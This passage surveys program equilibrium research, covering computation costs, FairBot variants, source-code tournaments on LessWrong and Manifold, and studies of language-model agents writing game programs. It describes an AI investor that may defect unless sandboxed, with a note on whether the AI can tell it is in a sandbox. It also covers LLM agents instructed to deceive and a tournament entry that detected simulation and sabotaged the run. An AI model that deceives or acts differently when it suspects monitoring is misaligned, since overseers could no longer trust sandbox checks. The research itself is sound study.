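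More natural scores support fewer outcomes, which makes it easier to agree on one. A second theorem assumes that the game is symmetric and that each player's payoff is the sum of separate amounts for the two moves, as in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. It also assumes that the score is symmetric, is lowest for copies, and gives little information when it is high. Both players then get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. If one player earned less, they could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program, so the lopsided split above is no longer possible.

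A score also suits neural networks. To read another network of the same size, a network needs an input at least as large as itself, and most successful networks are far larger than their inputs. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which a network has to learn one complicated function to cooperate and another to defect. Mutual cooperation gave each network −1 and mutual defection −5. The score was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on random inputs, plus noise.

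When the networks started from random settings and took turns learning to do well against each other, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both a copy of itself and randomly generated networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

The networks cooperated almost fully after this preparation but partly unlearned cooperation when they trained against each other. A random network is also easy to tell apart from a copy, and Oesterheld and colleagues warn that the same preparation may not teach a network to recognise an opponent that has learned to defect.

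### When payoffs shrink with running time

In the models so far, a slow program earns as much as a fast one, provided it finishes. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2008) instead multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps their own program takes and δ is slightly below 1. Fortnow suggested a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so that a billion steps reduce a payoff by about 0.1%. A program that never halts earns 0. If its opponent halts, the opponent gets the best payoff its move could have earned, so players can't hurt each other by stalling.

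Fortnow's model therefore doesn't need Tennenholtz's loop-free language. Players can submit any program, because running forever is its own punishment.

His equilibrium programs compare code, as CliqueBot does. If the codes match, the programs play an agreed combination of moves, which they can pick at random by combining random strings from both programs. If the codes don't match, the program simulates its opponent and chooses the move that gives the opponent the lowest payoff. Programs in this model are deterministic, so the simulation reveals the opponent's actual move. In rock-paper-scissors, the program could therefore win every time, whereas without seeing the opponent's move it could only hold the opponent to an even score on average.

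Harsher punishments support more outcomes. Fortnow's folk theorem covers both correlated and independent moves in games without negative payoffs, provided each player has some outcome better than their punishment. For any outcome that gives both players at least their punishment payoffs, some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to it with a δ close enough to 1.

Fortnow used chess to show how players change their behavior when computation reduces their payoffs. Suppose a win is worth 100, a draw 50 and a loss 1. If perfect play requires searching the whole game tree, the search reduces even a win to less than 1, and the player would do better to resign at once. Similarly, FairBot's blind search reduces a payoff of 2 to practically 0 after 10³⁶¹ steps, while DefectBot earns at least 1 almost immediately.

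### Charging for memory and randomness

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) lets payoffs depend on any measure of computation, such as time, memory, program length or random bits used. In one example, a player sees a large number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. The player should always work out the answer if computation doesn't reduce the payoff, but should decline if it does and the number is long enough.

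Charging for computation can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose rock-paper-scissors programs are charged 1 unit if they always make the same move and 2 if they randomise. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the charge, so nobody randomises. But every fixed move loses to another fixed move, so one player can always do better by switching. According to *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), an equilibrium is guaranteed if randomising is free and all the relevant probabilities are computable. In the basic version of this model, programs don't read each other's code, so the guarantee doesn't automatically cover program games.

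Charges can also help players cooperate. If two players know how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, the standard reasoning backward from the last round implies that they should always defect. In Halpern and Pass's model, players pay for memory and discount later payoffs. In a long enough game, the memory needed to defect near the end costs more than the defection is worth, so it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat.

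The answer depends on what the players pay for. In an earlier model by Ariel Rubinstein, players choose simple machines and pay for each internal state. Tit for tat needs one state for cooperating and another for defecting, but two copies playing each other never use the second. A player could delete that state, always cooperate, and pay less while the opponent made the same moves. Two copies of tit for tat are therefore not an equilibrium when players pay for states.

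### Why a player would switch to CooperateBot

Grounded FairBot has the same problem, as a calculation with Fortnow's kind of discount shows. Let ε be 0.05, and let each simulation in a program's run, including the nested ones, multiply its player's payoff by 0.99. A run against a copy contains exactly n simulations with probability 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ. Both programs always cooperate, so each player averages

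2 × 0.05 × (1 + 0.9405 + 0.9405² + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9405) ≈ 1.68,

where 0.9405 is 0.95 × 0.99.

Now suppose one player submits CooperateBot instead. The other player's grounded FairBot still cooperates every time, either outright or by copying CooperateBot's move. CooperateBot computes nothing, so its player gets the full payoff of 2. Switching gains 0.32, so the two grounded FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. A smaller charge makes the gain smaller, but any charge makes switching worthwhile.

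The table gives the average payoff of the player who submits the program in the left-hand column:

| | Against grounded FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded FairBot | 1.68 | 1.98 | 0.94 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 1.10 | 3 | 1 |

Once one player has switched to CooperateBot, the other can earn 3 instead of 1.98 by switching to DefectBot. The first player then does best to submit DefectBot too. Among these three programs, two DefectBots are the only pair where neither player can gain by switching.

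FairBot has the same weakness, because it also cooperates with CooperateBot, whose player again gets 2 without paying for a proof search. Giving FairBot a ready-made proof reduces the cost but doesn't remove it, because FairBot still has to check the proof.

Fortnow used similar reasoning to explain an exception to his folk theorem. In his example, one player gets a payoff of 1 from a particular move, whatever the other player does, and the agreed outcome also gives that player 1. That player therefore saves time by making the move immediately instead of running the agreed program. The other player can then do better by changing their own move, so the agreement does not hold.

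CliqueBot avoids the problem because it defects against any program with different code, including CooperateBot. A player who switches to a program that skips the comparison therefore earns at most 1, so two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium as long as the comparison uses up no more than half of the payoff of 2. If each unit of work multiplied the payoff by 0.99, the comparison could take up to 68 units. With Fortnow's δ, it could take almost 700 billion steps.

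CliqueBot compares code, which ensures that its opponent also carries out a comparison. FairBot and grounded FairBot respond only to what the opponent does against them, so the opponent's player can delete any computation that doesn't change the move. Treating programs the same if they act alike is therefore a weakness when players pay for computation, though it is otherwise an advantage of simulation.

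PrudentBot is an intermediate case. It defects against CooperateBot, so a player doesn't benefit from switching from PrudentBot to CooperateBot. But a player could submit a program that defects if the opponent's text is exactly DefectBot's and otherwise cooperates. This program passes both of PrudentBot's tests and earns almost 2, since it only compares a few characters. The other player can then replace PrudentBot with a DefectBot that contains an extra comment. Its text no longer matches DefectBot's exactly, so the first player's program cooperates and the other player earns 3.

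### Making the switch less attractive

Speeding up the simulation reduces the gain from switching to CooperateBot. If a compiler recognised two grounded FairBots and found the result using no more computation than a single simulation, each player would get 1.98, and switching would gain only 0.02. Raising ε also shortens the runs. At 1/2, the highest value that allows an equilibrium when computation is free, the gain is again about 0.02, but DefectBot also earns 2 against grounded FairBot.

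Players may ignore a gain this small if switching programs takes effort. In Halpern and Pass's example, anyone can download the equilibrium programs but would have to write any other program themselves. This would discourage players from switching to a complicated program, but CooperateBot takes only one line to write.

The incentive to switch from a grounded FairBot to CooperateBot grows if both payoffs are discounted by the total running time of the two programs, an option Fortnow mentions. Two grounded FairBots would then earn only 1.41 each, because the other player's simulations would also reduce each player's payoff. A player who switched to CooperateBot would get 1.98, so the gain from switching would rise from 0.32 to 0.57.

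If the organisers charge every player for the same amount of computer time, whether or not they use it, or pay for it themselves, a player saves nothing by computing less. The game is then the same as when computation is free, as long as the programs finish within the time allowed.

Players could also require that one subroutine match, as Howard suggested, but a player could include that subroutine and never run it. The comparison must cover enough of the program to rule this out, and the more it covers, the closer the program comes to being a CliqueBot.

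Similarity scores offer a more flexible version of this test. In the threshold example, a program that always cooperates in effect has an infinite threshold. That is infinitely far from a threshold of 1, so the other program defects. In the experiments, each network's inputs include the score, and the comparison covers how the networks respond to different scores. A network that cooperates with everyone therefore looks different from one that cooperates only with similar opponents. If the mediator does the comparison, the players don't have to use their own computation for it, but they have to trust the mediator's score.

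### Paying to check only some of the time

The remaining possibility is that players check their opponents because some opponents do defect. Suppose a player expects to meet only grounded FairBots and DefectBots. With a discount of 0.99 per simulation, grounded FairBot earns more than CooperateBot if at least about 25% of opponents are DefectBots. With a discount of 0.9999, about one DefectBot in 250 opponents is enough. Checking can therefore be worthwhile even when defectors are rare, provided the discount is close enough to 1 and there is some reason for defectors to remain in the population.

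Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, found equilibria in which one player pays to simulate the other and some defection persists. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and can let a company's AI system invest it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and the company gains $150,000. Alice can also walk away, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Without simulation, the company's AI would probably defect, so she walks away.

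Alice can now pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. The AI can't tell whether it is in the sandbox, or at least can't act on that knowledge. In one equilibrium, Alice simulates the AI with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the AI defects with probability 7%.

Neither side can gain by changing these probabilities. The company gets $25,000 if its AI cooperates. If the AI defects, the company gets $150,000 with probability 1/6, which is also $25,000 on average. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and avoids a 7% risk of losing $100,000, which is also worth $7,000, so she earns $16,250 on average whether she simulates or not.

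If the simulation cost only $3,500, Alice would still simulate with probability 5/6, because that probability keeps the company indifferent. The AI would defect half as often, with probability 3.5%, and Alice's average would rise to $20,625. If the simulation cost more than $20,000, this equilibrium would disappear.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation makes both players better off in a broad class of games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. Simulation can do harm in other games, for example when the players cooperate only if the simulated player can keep something private.

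The benefit also depends on whether the simulation reveals the move. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulations that reveal only the probability of each move. In its trust game, Alice and the robot's owner each gain 20 if the robot cooperates. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and the owner gains 100. Trusting the robot is at least as good for Alice as walking away if the probability of defection is at most 1/6. The owner can therefore set the probability at or just below 1/6, so Alice gains almost nothing on average and has no reason to pay for the simulation.

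A similar mixture exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players can choose only from the three programs in the table. In the calculated mixture, each player submits grounded FairBot with probability 53%, CooperateBot with probability 29% and DefectBot with probability 18%. All three programs then average about 1.63, only slightly less than the 1.68 that grounded FairBot earns against itself. There is enough DefectBot in the mixture to make checking worthwhile, and enough grounded FairBot to keep DefectBot from spreading.

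The mixture is no longer an equilibrium if players can submit any program. A player could submit one that cooperates if the opponent's text is grounded FairBot's and otherwise defects. It would get 2 from grounded FairBot, 3 from CooperateBot and 1 from DefectBot, or about 2.10 on average before the charge for comparing the texts. Alice can only find out what the AI will do by running the simulation, but players in a program game can often recognise a familiar opponent from its text, which takes much less computation.

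Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a fixed list of eight programs, with free computation and slightly different payoffs. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players choose FairBot with probability at least 1/9. FairBot can coexist with CooperateBot because the two earn the same. Every program in these equilibria cooperates with CooperateBot, so even a tiny charge for FairBot's search would make CooperateBot the better choice and break all of these equilibria. Players would keep submitting FairBot only if they met enough defectors to justify the charge.

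## What have people and language models submitted in practice?

Tournaments have usually limited computation instead of deducting points for it. In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament on LessWrong in which each program could read its opponent's source code. Entrants wrote in Scheme, whose programs are lists that other programs can easily take apart or run. A program had ten seconds to choose its move, and its code could be any length. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once, with the standard payoffs. A forum user offered the winner half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

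Margaret Sy won with 39 points. Her program ignored its opponent's code and chose at random, defecting about 80% of the time. The programs in second and third place also ignored the code and tossed a fair coin. If everyone had cooperated, every program would have scored 40.

### How much of the result was luck

Three people submitted CooperateBots, which scored 24, 26 and 28 although they behaved identically. The difference came entirely from opponents that chose at random. One reader later reran the tournament 100 times, and the order at the top changed:

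| Author | What the program did | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every match of the tournament | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Simulated its opponent and tried to exploit other simulators | 34 | 34.4 |
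| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a fair coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a fair coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | 26.1 |

Quinn's program owed part of its score to entries that tested their opponents by simulating them against CooperateBot. It passed this test and then defected in the real match. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes this weakness.

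The nine-second wait was aimed at programs that simulated it more than once, which would run past the ten-second limit and score 0 instead of the 1 they would have earned by defecting. Quinn got 1 point either way, so the wait helped only by lowering a rival's total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* says the most principled approach is to reward entrants in direct proportion to the payoffs their programs earn. A player rewarded that way would have had no reason to add the wait.

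Defection did well because so many entries would cooperate with a defector. Four of the 21 programs chose at random and three always cooperated. Against a program that cooperates with probability p whatever its opponent does, defecting earns 1 + 2p on average. Simulating the program and copying the result earns only 1 + p, because the simulated coin toss is independent of the real one.

Even so, random choice is not stable. Sy's program would have earned more on average by always defecting, as selbram's did, and commenters pointed out that a program could easily recognise the random entries and defect against them. The tournament measured how well each program did against the other 20, and the 21 programs together were clearly not a program equilibrium.

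### Why nobody searched for proofs

None of the entrants who described their programs included a proof search. Before the deadline, one participant asked whether a program could try to prove that its opponent would cooperate. Another replied that the program would need a theorem prover, which would have to prove theorems about itself and the opponent's prover.

The closest entry was nshepperd's, which began as a version of PrudentBot that used simulations instead of proofs. It originally cooperated only with programs that cooperated with it and defected against DefectBot. Nshepperd removed the second condition for fear that programs that test how their opponents treat CooperateBot would defect, but regretted this after learning that the entries included three CooperateBots it could have exploited. The program also crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran its own simulations, and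 it finished with 25 points.

Other entrants had trouble with Scheme too. One entrant who submitted CooperateBot had written more complex programs in Python but found them too hard to translate in time. HonoreDB's entry simulated its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot and defected if the opponent cooperated both times. Otherwise, it simulated the opponent's reply to the entry itself. This is close to the simulated version of PrudentBot's test. HonoreDB had to cut the program down at the last minute because of bugs, and it averaged 26.4 points, barely more than CooperateBot.

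Oesterheld told Filan that less was known about program games at the time and that many entries just looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He called the result "a little bit kind of nonsense", since a program can contain the right words and still defect. He remembered the winner as one of these programs, but Sy's program won by ignoring its opponent's code. The program that came last, with a score of 20, did check for words. For example, it cooperated if its opponent's code contained "quine".

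Participants knew about proof-based cooperation, so ignorance of the theory can't be the whole explanation. In the discussion before the deadline, they cited earlier work on program equilibrium and argued about FairBot, PrudentBot and programs that cooperate only with copies. But they had no practical way to submit a program that used proof-based cooperation.

### Grounded FairBot in the tournaments

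In the same discussion, a user called solipsist proposed grounded FairBot under the name MimicBot, years before Oesterheld published it. Others preferred to simulate a fixed number of levels, which gives the opponent a counter to exploit. BloodyShrimp's program exploited such counters by checking whether the length of its opponent's code changed, since lowering a counter before each simulation may change the code's length.

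Oesterheld later tested grounded FairBot in a tournament with visible source code and wrote up the test in 2018. Oesterheld's 2022 note cites that write-up for a Scheme version of the program but doesn't report how it placed.

Going by the payoffs in Mennen's tournament, grounded FairBot with ε close to 0 would have earned about 6 points in total from the three CooperateBots and, on average, a total of 4.2 from the three random programs that finished on top. DefectBot would have earned 9 and 5.4 from the same six opponents, leaving grounded FairBot 4.2 points behind. Grounded FairBot gains 1 point on DefectBot for each opponent that cooperates with it but defects against DefectBot, so it would have needed at least five such opponents among the other entries to catch up.

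A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and let programs simulate each other before every move. It received eleven entries. At least one, AnderBot, used a strategy similar to tit for tat without simulating its opponent.

### Programs of 240 characters

A later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, had much tighter rules. Entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, and a program that took more than a second to choose a move was disqualified from the whole tournament. The payoffs were again the standard ones, but each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and programs could see the match history as well as the opponent's code.

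Of the 62 submissions, 42 survived. The organiser, Isaac King, disqualified most of the others for errors or for changing variables that they weren't allowed to touch. He then added up each program's average payoff per game in its 42 matches, including one against itself:

| Program | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's | Simulated the opponent's reaction to being defected against | 85.5 |
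| Benjamin Cosman's | Used responses written in advance for particular opponents | 80.0 |
| Two "grim triggers" | Cooperated until the opponent defected, then always defected | 68.7 and 68.3 |
| Tit for tat | Copied the opponent's last move | 66.2 |
| DefectBot | Always defected | 57.0 |
| CooperateBot | Always cooperated | 42.3 |

Universal cooperation would have given everyone 84 points, and only Multicore's program did better. The average was 59.5.

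The winner ran three simulations before each move:

```
a = opponent's next move, given the real history
b = opponent's move after that, if I defect now
c = opponent's move after that, if I defect again
if a = C, b = D and c = D: play tit for tat
otherwise: defect
```

It always cooperated with its own copy, and otherwise cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with it and retaliate if it defected. In a one-shot game, a simulating program has no good way to test whether its opponent would cooperate even if it defected. In a repeated game, it can run the opponent on a made-up history in which the simulator has already defected.

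The simulations couldn't cause an infinite regress, because Multicore's winning program showed the simulated opponent tit for tat's code instead of its own, and tit for tat doesn't simulate its opponent. An opponent could in principle have recognised the substitute and cooperated only when it saw that code. This would have done little damage in a long match, since Multicore's program answers a real defection by defecting in the next game, but in a one-game match it would have had no chance to respond.

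Simulating an opponent could also get a program disqualified, because one entry shut down the entire tournament program whenever it detected that it was being simulated. Multicore avoided this by fitting a new simulation function into the 240 characters, so that an opponent couldn't detect the simulation.

### Reading the opponent in advance

The next three programs in the ranking relied on work their authors had done beforehand. Each person could enter three programs but had to make at least two of them public, and every program received its opponent's number. One public entry, which finished fourth with 74.9 points, cooperated with program 2 (tit for tat), defected against all the others numbered below 14, and played grim trigger against the rest. Its author had read the opponents' code, so the program only had to look up a number. Barasz and colleagues objected to this kind of list of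 known opponents.

Simple text checks did much worse. One entry cooperated if the opponent's code contained "r = 1", the command for cooperating, and another cooperated if the code was longer than 15 characters. They scored 55 and 50, so both would have done better by always defecting, although Filan, who came third in the tournament, thought simple checks were better than nothing for people who couldn't fit anything cleverer into the limit.

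None of the entries is known to have searched for proofs, and it's hard to see how one could have done so in 240 characters.

Betting also influenced the results. An entrant called roma explained that the best way to make a profit was to bet on a strong program that somebody else had already submitted and increase its chance of winning. All three of roma's programs helped Multicore's, without any prior arrangement, and so did a fourth entry that chose whom to cooperate with by number. Multicore analysed 100 reruns and found that the top five would have kept their order without this kind of help. But the winner could earn 3 points from each of the four programs, compared with 1 from an ordinary defector, so it probably wouldn't have passed 84 without them.

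For the sequel, Manifold raised the limit to 300 characters and provided a simulation function with its own time limit. An entrant reported that calls to this function regularly timed out, even with 200 milliseconds to simulate a simple program, so the method that had won the first tournament was now unreliable. King explained that the new system started a separate process for each program, which was far slower than the direct calls in the first tournament.

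### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied how language models read and write programs. They first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against CooperateBot. To keep the models from relying on names and comments, they removed the comments and, in the hardest version, replaced every name with a random string. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time with the original names and 84% with the random ones. Models made more mistakes when a strategy involved chance.

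This question is easier than the one in a program game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner got the correct answers by running the strategies, which a program could also do. Players in a program game might also try to mislead a reader of their code, whereas these strategies came from a public library whose contributors weren't trying to do that.

In the main experiment, pairs of agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other. Each agent described a strategy in words and then wrote it in Python. The programs received each other's code and played a ten-round game. Both agents then saw the results and the opponent's program, and each wrote a new program. They did this ten times in each run, with ten runs for every pairing.

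One of the games was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scored 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one player defected, the defector scored 5 and the other player 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting colored coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own color and loses 2 when the opponent takes a coin of that color.

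Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone (the cooperative agents), and some to use deception where it helped. All three types generally earned the most when paired with a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents.

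Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced whether each program used its opponent's code while it ran. Programs did this most in the first round of writing and much less afterward. The agents still read each other's code between rounds and wrote their conclusions into the next program, much as the Manifold entrants had done with their lists of numbers. A second model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one.

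The trace measures how much a program used the opponent's code but doesn't distinguish text matching from parsing or simulation, so it can't rank those methods. One deceptive agent's program for the Coin Game simulated each of its possible moves and chose the one with the best result after the opponent's reply. But it assumed the opponent would reply greedily and didn't run the opponent's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner didn't include formal verification in their analysis and left open whether programs written by language models can meet machine-checked safety proofs.

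In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe as nearly optimal. Two plain tit for tats are not a program equilibrium, however. They earn 30 points each over ten rounds, but a program that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 against tit for tat, because no round is left in which the opponent can respond. A program that reads its opponent's code could detect the planned defection and defect from the start, but the agents had largely stopped writing such programs.

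Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate how a population of the three types would change if the more successful types spread. Agents that simply maximised their payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive one. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three sets of instructions given to one 2025 model. It doesn't test whether a player could do better with a program that none of those agents wrote, such as tit for tat with a defection in the last round.
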